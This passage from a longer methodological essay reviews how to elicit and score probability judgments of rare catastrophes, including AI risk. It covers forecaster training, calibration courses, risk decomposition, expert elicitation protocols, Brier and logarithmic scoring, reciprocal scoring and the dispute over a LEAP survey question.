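A respondent may misread the question or not know how often similar events happen, and a better answer scale won't fix either problem. Designers can address both before they ask for a number. The best-tested preparation is an hour of training in probability, but most of the people who took it were highly educated volunteers forecasting ordinary political events.

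### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years of the tournament. The training material changed from year to year but was always meant to take an hour or less. Forecasters learned to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed and watch for biases such as overconfidence. Later versions added quizzes and advice on politics, such as working out what the most powerful people involved want.

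| Year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as under the definition given earlier. The first year's gain is equivalent to raising the probability of the right answer from about 54% to 56%. That is a good improvement for an hour of preparation, but it is small compared with errors of several orders of magnitude.

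In the first year, another group learned to imagine best and worst cases and to challenge their own assumptions. They improved by 11%, about as much as the group that learned about probability. The control group received no training, so perhaps any hour of preparation would have made people more careful.

The gains were less certain among newcomers, who are the closest match to people answering a survey. In years 2 to 4, trained newcomers scored 10%, 3% and 7% better than untrained ones, but no single year's difference was statistically significant. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones from the same years, using a language model to score the reasoning in their written explanations. The trained group cited more facts and used more statistical reasoning, but the two groups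 were almost equally accurate. One difference between the two analyses is that Chang and colleagues counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. So an hour of training seems to change how newcomers reason, but a designer can't count on it to make their forecasts more accurate.

In two of the four years, the training helped partly because trained people made more forecasts per question, revising their answers over months as news came in. People who answer a survey only once can't get that part of the benefit.

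If training helps weaker forecasters most, it makes sense to train the public but not superforecasters. There was a hint of this in the first year, when scenario training helped people with high scores on reasoning and numeracy tests less than it helped others, but the pattern did not recur in later years. About two thirds of the volunteers had some postgraduate education, so they probably differed from each other much less than superforecasters differ from the general public. The experiment could therefore easily have missed an important difference in how much training helps those two groups. Chang and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether more advanced training would help superforecasters.

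In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who ticked reference classes were the most accurate. But they may have used reference classes mainly on easier questions, where good historical data existed. The method could also mislead people about AI, because someone who learns to start from the past will usually expect little change, as superforecasters did.

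### Calibration courses for experts

For domain experts, the best evidence comes from Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The analysts judged whether statements were true, such as one city being larger than another, and said how confident they were. They also gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

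During the course, the analysts answered practice questions and saw how well their confidence matched their results. They also learned to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, and to check their confidence with imaginary bets. Someone who says she is 80% sure of an answer chooses between winning $1,000 if she is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number.

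The analysts' ranges had been much too narrow, and after the course they were far better calibrated. But on the true-or-false questions, the analysts had been underconfident, and the course made them more so. The analysts who improved most on one task weren't the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and didn't teach analysts to judge how much they knew. They had no untrained comparison group, so they can't rule out that practice alone changed the results.

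Lowering people's confidence could have a large effect on estimates of rare events. An expert who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance is 99.9% confident that it won't happen. If a course makes her 99% confident instead, her estimate of the risk rises tenfold, whether or not it was too low before.

The imaginary bet also works badly for catastrophes, because money would be of little use to the respondent after one. A designer could replace the wheel with a lottery of 10,000 tickets and ask whether she would rather win if the catastrophe happens or if her ticket comes up. She may choose the lottery only because she could still use the money, and then lower her estimate even though she thinks the catastrophe is just as likely as before.

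### Base rates and background briefings

A base rate is how often something happens in a reference class. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies were highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered how common such weapons were. Eight of 194 countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them, which gives a base rate of 4%. The rate rises to 13% if we also count chemical and biological weapons, and to 17% if we then narrow the class to the Middle East. These figures couldn't settle the question, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and so wasn't a typical country. But if the analysts had considered them, they would have had to explain why their own estimate was so much higher.

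Many practising forecasters start from the base rate. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, one recalls a mentor's advice to enter it as the first forecast and update it over time.

Past frequencies are less helpful for catastrophes, because many have never happened. If an event hasn't occurred in 1,000 years, we can be fairly sure that its annual probability was below about 0.3%, since a probability that high would leave only a 5% chance of going 1,000 years without one. For a technology that has existed for 20 years, the same calculation gives 14%. A short record without a catastrophe therefore can't help anyone choose between 1% and 0.001%.

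Superforecasters probably need a briefing on the subject more than one on base rates, which they already use. A briefing on AI might describe what current systems can do, how quickly their test scores have risen and why specialists disagree about the danger. Experts already know most of this but may not consider how often similar events have happened. The virologists who greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the laboratory tasks might have given lower estimates if they had first read how novices did in similar trials. The public would benefit from a short briefing on both the subject and base rates.

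Warning experts about their biases is unlikely to work. Chang and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that warnings are the cheapest approach but the least effective. They also found that people neglect base rates less when they learn a procedure for using them. A survey could require experts to write down a reference class and its base rate before entering a forecast.

All of this is plausible, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that briefed a random half of each group. Karger and colleagues gave every group the same background in their 2026 study of AI's economic effects, so they had no unbriefed participants for comparison.

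Whoever writes the briefing also influences the answers. In the Iraq example, a respondent shown only the nuclear weapons figure would start from 4%, and one shown only the Middle East figure would start from 17%. A designer can measure this influence by giving random halves of the sample different reference classes. To learn what the public already believes, the survey should ask for a probability both before and after the briefing.

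### Breaking a risk into steps

People can also estimate a small probability by multiplying larger ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system will be able to design a dangerous virus within five years. If that happens, she thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will use it to release one, and if someone does, a 2% chance that the virus will kill at least a tenth of humanity.

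10% × 5% × 2% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

Someone asked about each step separately never has to judge whether something has a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends diagrams of such steps partly for this reason. The advantage could be large if people's answers drift towards an equal split between "yes" and "no". In the simple model used earlier, with a 5% weight on the equal split, someone who believed the risk was 0.01% would answer 2.5% when asked directly, about 250 times too high. Asked about the three steps, she would answer 12%, 7.25% and 4.4%. These multiply to 0.038%, only about four times too high.

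But the calculation covers only one route to the catastrophe. The virus might also escape from a laboratory by accident, or the AI system might act without anyone's instruction. If three other routes each had a probability of 0.02%, the total would be about 0.07%, seven times the forecaster's figure. Adding detail to a story makes it easier to forget that the event could happen in another way.

Listing many routes can cause the opposite error. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* warns that people often give a set of possibilities a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its members. Someone might put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 1%, then give four separate causes 0.5% each, which adds up to 2%. If someone gives each of 50 causes at least 0.1% because they are reluctant to dismiss any of them, the total will be at least 5%. A designer should ask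 for the total as well as the parts, and show respondents any contradiction so that they can decide which number to change.

Multiplying also gives the wrong answer when people treat connected steps as independent. They need to estimate each probability after the first assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of being able to design a dangerous virus. She thinks the chance that someone will release one is 32% if AI can design it and 2% if it can't, which gives a weighted average of 5%. She should use 32% for the second step, which makes the final result 0.064%. If she uses 5%, her answer will be less than a sixth of what it should be.

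The same error can also make an estimate too high. If governments would respond to such an AI system with much stricter controls, the chance of a release might be only 0.5% once the system exists. The correct result would then be 0.001%, and multiplying by the overall 5% instead would give a figure ten times too high. Questions should therefore state the condition each time, as in "Suppose an AI system can design such a virus. How likely is it that someone will release one?"

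*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests that specialists may be better than superforecasters at choosing which events to put in the diagram, even if superforecasters give more accurate probabilities. So experts could draw up the steps and routes, superforecasters could criticise the list and add what was missing, and both could estimate the probabilities. Members of the public could answer three or four of the questions, and software could multiply their answers. None of this seems to have been tested on rare catastrophes, so a random part of each group should answer the direct question instead, to show how much the steps change the result.

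### Protocols for small panels of experts

Engineers, ecologists and health agencies have long needed probabilities from specialists when data are scarce, and they have developed formal protocols for eliciting them. Three of these protocols are especially well known.

The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, is a structured workshop. Experts first read a summary of the evidence and practise making probability judgments. Each then privately gives a range and a central estimate for an uncertain quantity, such as the number of people a disease will infect. A facilitator turns each expert's answers into a probability curve and shows the curves to the group, and the experts discuss why the curves differ. Finally, they agree on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after listening to the discussion.

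IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see everyone's answers without names, discuss the differences and privately answer again. Unlike in the Sheffield framework, they don't have to agree, because the facilitator combines the second answers with a formula, usually a simple average.

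In Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer the real questions along with perhaps ten or more test questions from their own field, whose answers the researcher knows and they don't. For each question, they give three quantiles (5%, 50% and 95%). Experts whose ranges on the test questions are both well calibrated and narrow get more weight in the final result.

Researchers have tested IDEA and Cooke's method on questions with known answers, but these tests can't show how well either works for catastrophes that have never happened.

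The protocols are designed for a few specialists because much of their value comes from personal attention. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes the facilitator as an expert in the process who may manage the experts' discussion or help them use software. A good facilitator notices when someone has confused a median with an average, or has given a narrow range to look knowledgeable. Surveying 2,000 people in panels of eight would take 250 workshops. Cooke's method also needs test questions from a field that all the experts share, and the general public has no shared field.

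Several parts would still work in a large survey. Everyone can read a one-page summary of the evidence, give a low and a high value before a best guess, and answer some test questions. Mikkola and colleagues note that software can take over the facilitator's role in some methods. For example, it could prompt a respondent to reconsider a best guess that lies outside her own range. But it can't easily check whether she has a sensible reason for an unusual answer, and thousands of people can't agree on one curve.

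Asking for a range can distort answers about very small probabilities. Suppose someone's lowest plausible value is 1 in a million and her highest is 1 in 1,000. If she picks the midpoint as her best guess, she will answer about 1 in 2,000 if she thinks in percentages, but about 1 in 32,000 if she thinks in factors of ten. The instructions should therefore explain that the best guess doesn't have to be in the middle.

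Superforecasters are few enough for workshops and comfortable with probability, so the facilitator could spend less time on the method and more on the subject.

### Checking that people have understood

People can misread even a carefully worded question, and the researchers running LEAP had to drop one because many people had. A comprehension check tests whether people understand a question before they answer it. It can test whether they know what counts as the event: "If a disease killed 5% of the people alive, would that be a catastrophe under our definition?" It can also test whether they can read the scale: "Which is more likely, a 1 in 1,000 chance or a 1 in 10,000 chance?"

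A single two-option question is a weak test, because half the people who don't know the answer will guess it correctly. With three such questions, only one in eight of them will get all three right.

Excluding everyone who fails a question about small numbers makes the remaining answers easier to interpret, but the sample no longer represents the general public. If 30% fail, those left will be more numerate than the population and probably better educated. The researcher can reweight the sample by education, but can't recover what the excluded people believe. If the survey is supposed to show how large a risk voters think they face, it should include the people who fail, because they can vote too.

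Excluding people can also spoil an experiment on answer formats. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to percentages or "1 in X" and then exclude anyone who fails a question about their scale. If "1 in X" confuses more people, the "1 in X" group will lose more of its less numerate members. Any difference in the answers could then come from the people who are left rather than the format. To avoid this, researchers should run the check before assigning people to a format, or keep everyone.

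It is usually better to teach people who fail than to exclude them. The survey can explain the right answer and then ask a similar question with different numbers, so that people can't pass by remembering the first answer. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Good Judgment Project's training included questions of this kind, but the project didn't test what they contributed. Researchers can report the results with and without people who also fail the second question. Excluding people makes more sense when they are clearly not reading, such as someone who finishes a half-hour survey in two minutes, provided the researchers set the rule in advance.

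Experts and superforecasters need checks too, though mostly on definitions. An AI researcher may have her own idea of what "catastrophe" means and skip the survey's definition. If a panel has only a few dozen experts, losing many of them would leave too few answers, and sending her a short message asking her to reread the definition takes almost no effort.

### Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000

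These probabilities are easy to tell apart in a lottery, since one with 100,000 tickets is plainly harder to win than one with 10,000. A catastrophe has no such number to count, so a forecaster has to work out its probability from what she knows about the causes.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether training can teach this. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters made finer distinctions as the tournament went on. Mellers and colleagues report that the average forecaster used 22 different probabilities in the second year and 30 in each of the next two. But forecasters could use only whole percentages, so they got no practice with probabilities below 1%.

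People normally learn calibration by seeing whether the events they forecast happen, but events this rare almost never do. The alternative is to tell forecasters the true probability right after they answer.

Official statistics make this possible for some everyday hazards. Mellers and colleagues give the annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the US as 1 in 3.5 million for the years 1970 to 2007, and the risk of dying in a flood as 1 in 8 million. If a trainee guessed 1 in 50,000 for terrorism, the software could immediately show her that she was 70 times too high, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. She could answer 20 such questions in 15 minutes. Such training can reach many people cheaply. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes an online calibration game that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned for its staff and then released to the public.

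However, people who study statistics on hazards mostly learn facts about those hazards. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes practice in simulated worlds, where trainees would estimate probabilities below 1% and learn to tell stable systems from ones that can run out of control. For example, a computer could simulate an epidemic a million times, so that an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur in about 100 runs, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 in about ten. The trainee would read how the disease spreads, estimate the chance that it infects half the population, and then see the answer. In the next world, the disease might spread a little more easily, and she would learn whether that multiplied the risk by two or by a thousand.

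The same proposal warns that training in one subject rarely carries over to another, even when the two look similar. Kelly and Mandel's analysts didn't show related improvements on two kinds of question about the same cities. A trainee might therefore become very good at forecasting simulated epidemics without getting any better at forecasting AI. Practice could still teach her how large the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 is, and how to reach such small probabilities by multiplying larger ones, but not how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

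Researchers could test the training by giving it to a random half of each group. They could then ask everyone about a kind of simulated world that nobody had practised on and measure the errors in orders of magnitude. There are too few superforecasters to measure a small effect precisely. The public sample could be much larger, so researchers could also use it to test whether 15 minutes of practice works as well as an hour.

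Until someone does this, a designer with little time should spend it on definitions and a short briefing, because respondents at every skill level need both. In the table, "plausible" means there is reason to expect a benefit but no one has tested it directly in that group.

| Preparation | General public | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of probability training | Plausible: tested only on well-educated volunteers, with uncertain gains for newcomers | Plausible | Plausible, but they may have little left to gain |
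| Calibration course | Plausible | Tested on intelligence analysts without a control group: it mainly lowered confidence | Plausible |
| Base rates and background | Plausible: a short version of both | Plausible: mainly base rates | Plausible: mainly the subject |
| Breaking a risk into steps | Plausible if others supply the steps | Plausible for rare catastrophes | Plausible for rare catastrophes |
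| Formal protocols | Plausible in part, without workshops | IDEA and Cooke's method tested on questions with known answers, but not on rare catastrophes | Plausible |
| Comprehension checks | Plausible: definitions and the scale | Plausible: mainly definitions | Plausible: mainly definitions |
| Practice with very small probabilities | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

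## Scoring and checking forecasts of rare or distant events

To tell whether a new answer scale or a training course has helped, researchers need to be able to measure how accurate the answers are. Large errors in forecasts of rare events barely change the usual score, and few such events occur to check the forecasts against. With distant events, the outcome comes too late for anybody to be rewarded or to learn from it.

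### What a mistake costs

Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. If the event happens, her squared error is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, her squared error is q². Her expected Brier score is therefore:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

Someone who knew the true probability p would still have an average Brier score of p(1 − p), and a forecaster who says q instead adds only (p − q)² to that. If the true probability is 0.1% and she says 1%, she adds 0.009², or 0.000081. If she earns $100 times one minus her Brier score, exaggerating the risk tenfold costs her less than a cent on average, so she has almost no financial reason to spend another hour on the question.

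The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends it for catastrophes because it reacts more to errors at low probabilities. The expected cost of a mistake is:

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

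| True probability | Stated probability | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |

The two rules use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Under the Brier score, the penalty for calling a 1-in-1,000 risk 1% is less than a hundredth of the penalty for giving a coin toss a 60% chance of heads. Under the logarithmic score, it is a third. The logarithmic score also penalises understating the risk. The penalty for calling the same risk one in a million is almost as large as for calling it 1%, whereas under the Brier score it is about 80 times smaller.

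Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. Some scholars want a rule that penalizes underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, because an underestimate could do far more harm. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* rejects this, arguing that a skewed rule would confuse forecasters and damage the credibility of their numbers. Policymakers can instead account for the greater potential harm of underestimates when they decide how to act on an honest estimate.

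Under the logarithmic score, anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. This is probably a bigger problem for the public, many of whom type 0% to mean "hardly any chance", than for superforecasters, who will understand the danger. A minimum answer of, say, 1 in 100 million would limit the worst score to about −18. All the groups need the same minimum, or their scores won't be comparable.

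Changing the scoring rule gives people a better reason to think carefully, but it doesn't produce more evidence. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1%. On the logarithmic score, the first beats the second by 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and loses by 2.3 if it does. Even if 0.1% is the right probability, a single event can put the first forecaster behind for hundreds of questions.

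### The rule of three

If each of N independent events has probability p, the chance that none happens is (1 − p)ᴺ. For small p this is close to e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if none of the N events happens, a researcher can rule out, with 95% confidence, that each had a probability above about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim to reject | Questions needed, with no event happening | Time at 100 to 150 questions a year |
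|---|---|---|
| Each event had a 1 in 100 chance | 300 | 2 to 3 years |
| Each event had a 1 in 1,000 chance | 3,000 | 20 to 30 years |
| Each event had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance | 3,000,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 years |

The last column uses the Good Judgment Project's pace. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by one of the project's forecasters, says that around 100 questions are needed to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. That may be enough for ordinary questions about politics, but if 100 rare events all fail to happen, the result rules out only probabilities above about 3%.

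The questions also have to be independent. Three hundred questions about different AI disasters could all depend on the same few facts, such as how well companies control their systems. If those controls work, they may prevent all 300 disasters, and we would learn little more than we would from a handful of questions.

It can take much less evidence to reject a forecast that is far too low. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a probability of one in a million, her forecasts imply a 0.03% chance that at least one will happen. A single event would be strong evidence against those forecasts, but little evidence against forecasts of 1 in 1,000 each, which imply a 26% chance of at least one.

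Forecasts of milder events can be checked sooner. In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will check some forecasts from its 2022 tournament, including one on which superforecasters and experts agreed. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each. But a group could forecast ordinary epidemics well and still be badly wrong about the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity.

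### A test of whether groups need different formats

Researchers can test judgments of small probabilities without waiting for outcomes by asking about events whose probabilities are already known, such as a man in his fifties dying of a particular illness within a year. They can measure the error in each answer immediately, whereas watching one man for a year would tell them almost nothing about its accuracy.

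Karger and colleagues have already shown with *ForecastBench* that superforecasters and the public can answer random selections from one large set of questions. A test of answer formats could use the same plan:

1. Recruit 1,000 members of the public, 300 domain experts and 60 superforecasters, and give them all the same time limit.
2. Write 200 questions with known answers, spread evenly by order of magnitude from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million.
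3. Randomly split each group. Half answer ten questions in percentages and half in "1 in X", and then they swap formats for ten new questions. Either everyone sees the comparison events or nobody does.
4. Record each error in orders of magnitude, as positive if the answer is too high and negative if it is too low.
5. Compare the effect of the format on the typical error in each group.

The direction of errors should be measured separately from their size. Someone who is ten times too high on one question and ten times too low on the next has an average error of zero, but a typical error of one order of magnitude. The average shows whether a format pushes answers up or down, and the typical size shows whether it makes them more accurate. In his reply to Morris, Stan Pinsent guessed that people would much more often say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely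 think about anything that unlikely. This experiment would test his guess in all three groups.

Asking each person 20 questions partly makes up for the shortage of superforecasters. If errors on single questions vary by one order of magnitude, and the effect of the format varies between people by half an order, the study could estimate the difference between the formats to within about 0.17 orders for superforecasters and 0.04 for the public. If "1 in X" added 1.3 orders to the public's error, as in the invented example at the start, the study would easily detect it. It would miss an improvement of 0.1 orders among superforecasters, but so small an improvement would hardly justify a separate format.

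Experts should get some questions from their own field. Epidemiologists could estimate the rates of uncommon diseases. AI specialists could estimate how often a language model makes a particular kind of mistake, which researchers would measure by running the model a million times. The questions for every group should be too obscure to look up within the time limit.

Skill at estimating such risks may not carry over to unprecedented ones. People can judge the risk of a rare disease partly from cases they have heard about, but there are no past cases of human extinction. A format might help people turn remembered cases into numbers but be useless when they have none to recall. Researchers could look for signs of this by testing formats on familiar hazards, obscure ones and the simulated worlds that FRI plans to use. If a format's advantage shrinks as the questions become less familiar, there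 is little reason to expect it to help with extinction. If the advantage persists, it might apply to extinction too, but that would still be a guess.

For the catastrophe questions themselves, researchers can at least check whether a person's answers are consistent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* gives the example of someone who thinks a war within three years is less likely than a war in one of those years. Pinsent suggested restating a pair of answers in words. If someone puts the risk from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, she could be told that she attributes 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics and asked if she agrees. Such checks are easy enough to use with every group. They can show that a question format produces contradictions, but they can't show that the answers are accurate, because answers that are all a thousand times too high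 can still be consistent.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. It is meant to give them a reason to think hard about a catastrophe even when their forecasts can't be checked against the outcome for decades, which testing them on known hazards can't do. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast comes to the other team's median. The organiser can calculate the scores as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the year 2100.

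A prize for matching answers doesn't by itself reward accuracy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win only if they all give the same answer. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers wins if all three give it, so they could all say zero and still win. But if everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always does the serious work, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, the others can win only by doing it too.

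A simple model shows what happens if forecasters don't trust each other's judgment. Let a be how much a forecaster cares about being right and b how much she cares about the prize. If she loses out in proportion to the squared distance from the truth and from the others' average, her best answer is:

(a × her own estimate + b × her prediction of the others' average) / (a + b)

If a forecaster expects the others to be right on average, her own estimate matches the one she expects from them, and she reports what she believes. But if she thinks a risk is 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is 4%.

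Karger and colleagues discuss three other ways the method can fail. A forecaster may ignore something that only she knows, because the other team won't have taken it into account. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Forecasters may be lazy, which organisers can discourage by requiring visible contributions to team discussions. They may also arrange their answers with a friend on the other team, and organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams' membership secret.

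In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people from Prolific, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three kinds of reward. One group competed for $100 prizes by forecasting close to the actual outcomes, and another by forecasting close to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters. The third could win the same prizes only by lottery. A separate group of 17 superforecasters also competed to forecast close to the actual outcomes.

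| Group | Participants | Median score, best guesses | Median score, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Public, rewarded for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Public, rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, rewarded for matching the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Lower scores are better, and the units are standard deviations of the lottery group's scores. Reciprocal scoring produced best guesses as accurate as those from ordinary scoring, and both were clearly better than no reward for accuracy. When the researchers also scored people's ranges, ordinary scoring did slightly better. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate ordinary people. But the lowest quantile in the survey was 5%, so the experiment didn't test the method on rare events.

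Reciprocal scoring can't penalise an error that both teams share, as a second study shows. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen elite forecasters each spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But the forecasters' combined median for deaths that year, without any new policy, was 280,000, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

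For the same reason, reciprocal scoring can't show which answer format is right. Two teams drawn from FRI's public sample could probably have earned good scores in either format by predicting each other's answers about extinction, even though the answers differed so much between formats. Reciprocal scoring also has the same problem with small probabilities as the Brier score if it uses squared distances. Someone who says 1% when the other team's median is 0.1% is penalized only 0.000081. Measuring the distance in orders of magnitude would fix this, but it wouldn't fix shared bias.

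Superforecasters fit the method's assumptions best, because they have records that others can trust. But those records are mostly for much more likely events, and the only test with elite forecasters had no comparison group using ordinary scoring. People who predicted others' answers well in the 2022 tournament also tended to give lower estimates of risk, but they may have known what most people thought.

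Nobody seems to have tested reciprocal scoring on domain experts in a controlled experiment, and it suits them less well. An engineer at an AI company may have confidential information that the other team lacks, and the prize would encourage her to ignore it. Experts also belong to camps that disagree about AI risk even after months of debate, so they can't assume that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. A team that expects its rivals to be alarmist may give an alarmist forecast to match them instead of studying the question.

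For the public, it matters whose forecasts people are asked to match. In the 2021 experiment, people tried to match superforecasters, which gave them a reason to look for good information. If they had tried to match one another, the best strategy might have been to guess a popular opinion. Neither method works for a survey meant to record what the public believes, because in both, people predict what someone else will say.

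### The panel question about AI progress

A dispute over one LEAP question shows how easily people confuse their own beliefs with what they expect others to believe. In the panel's first report, which Murphy and colleagues released on 10 November 2025, one question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress) as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Long descriptions of the scenarios followed the question. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The report presented this as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid.

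In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. She imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. By then they will all know, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance has no obvious way to say so. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

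The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out how far apart the answers could be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel's most common choice has a 90% chance of being "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The panel then has about a 36% chance of choosing "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). If she instead expects 90% or 20% of panellists to choose "rapid" in those two cases, her best forecast of the share depends on the scoring rule. It is about 36% with squared errors, which LEAP uses, but 20% with absolute errors, because 20% is the more likely of the two shares.

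The same calculation can be run backwards to infer an expert's belief from her answer. If she answers 23%, she believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance under those assumptions about the panel, or a 23% chance if she trusts the panel completely. The problem is worse for rare events. If 2% of panellists would tick the wrong box by mistake, the best answer for a one-in-a-million catastrophe is still about 2%.

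Probably few respondents did such calculations. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the task at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered it, said he misread it as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes. If a superforecaster can make this mistake, many of the members of the public who answered the same question probably did too.

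Connacher Murphy defended the design on the grounds that reasonable people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct question. A later vote gives the researchers a result they can use to reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger added that some panellists may choose "rapid" whatever happens, and that asking such a person what her peers will say separates her own view from the panel's. Titotal replied that one number can't separate the two, because a person who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may expect the panellists to choose at random.

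Murphy cited the 2021 work on reciprocal scoring in support, but in reciprocal scoring forecasters predict other people's probabilities, so if everyone believes 23%, the right answer is 23%. In the LEAP question, they predict votes that people will cast after seeing what happened, and those votes needn't resemble anyone's earlier probability.

By 2 December 2025 FRI had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. It made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger argued that the correction had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the problem with one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest.

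Bouchard had also complained that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress, which might have raised people's expectations. Murphy answered that respondents only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Neither could show whether the descriptions had influenced the answers, because that would require a second version with a slower scenario.

Titotal proposed asking separately for the respondent's own probability of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. In 2030, researchers can score the predictions about the panel, while answers to the first, direct question show what respondents believe. Superforecasters and experts could reasonably answer all three. For the public, the direct question is probably enough, because each extra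 layer of prediction makes misreading more likely.

### Probabilities and the size of the loss

Even a perfectly scored probability may leave out what matters most. In 2022 Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about extreme risks, and two co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers defended it in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), and Taleb, Richman and colleagues replied with a mathematical argument in *The Probability Conflation* (2023).

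They distinguish the probability P(K) that a loss exceeds some threshold K from the expected loss due to all outcomes above K. The expected loss is:

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, for x from K upwards

The first part counts every disaster as if it only just passed the threshold, and the second adds the damage beyond it. If very large disasters are not much rarer than moderately large ones, the second part can be far bigger than the first.

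For example, suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. The first part is 10,000 expected deaths. If only 1 in 100 pandemics that pass a million deaths go on to pass 10 million, and the same ratio holds for each further factor of ten, the total is about 20,000. If the ratio is instead about 1 in 3, the total is about 1.8 million, even with deaths capped at a world population of eight billion. A forecaster who correctly says 1% has not told us which ratio is right. Taleb and colleagues argue that wars and pandemics are like the second case, or worse.

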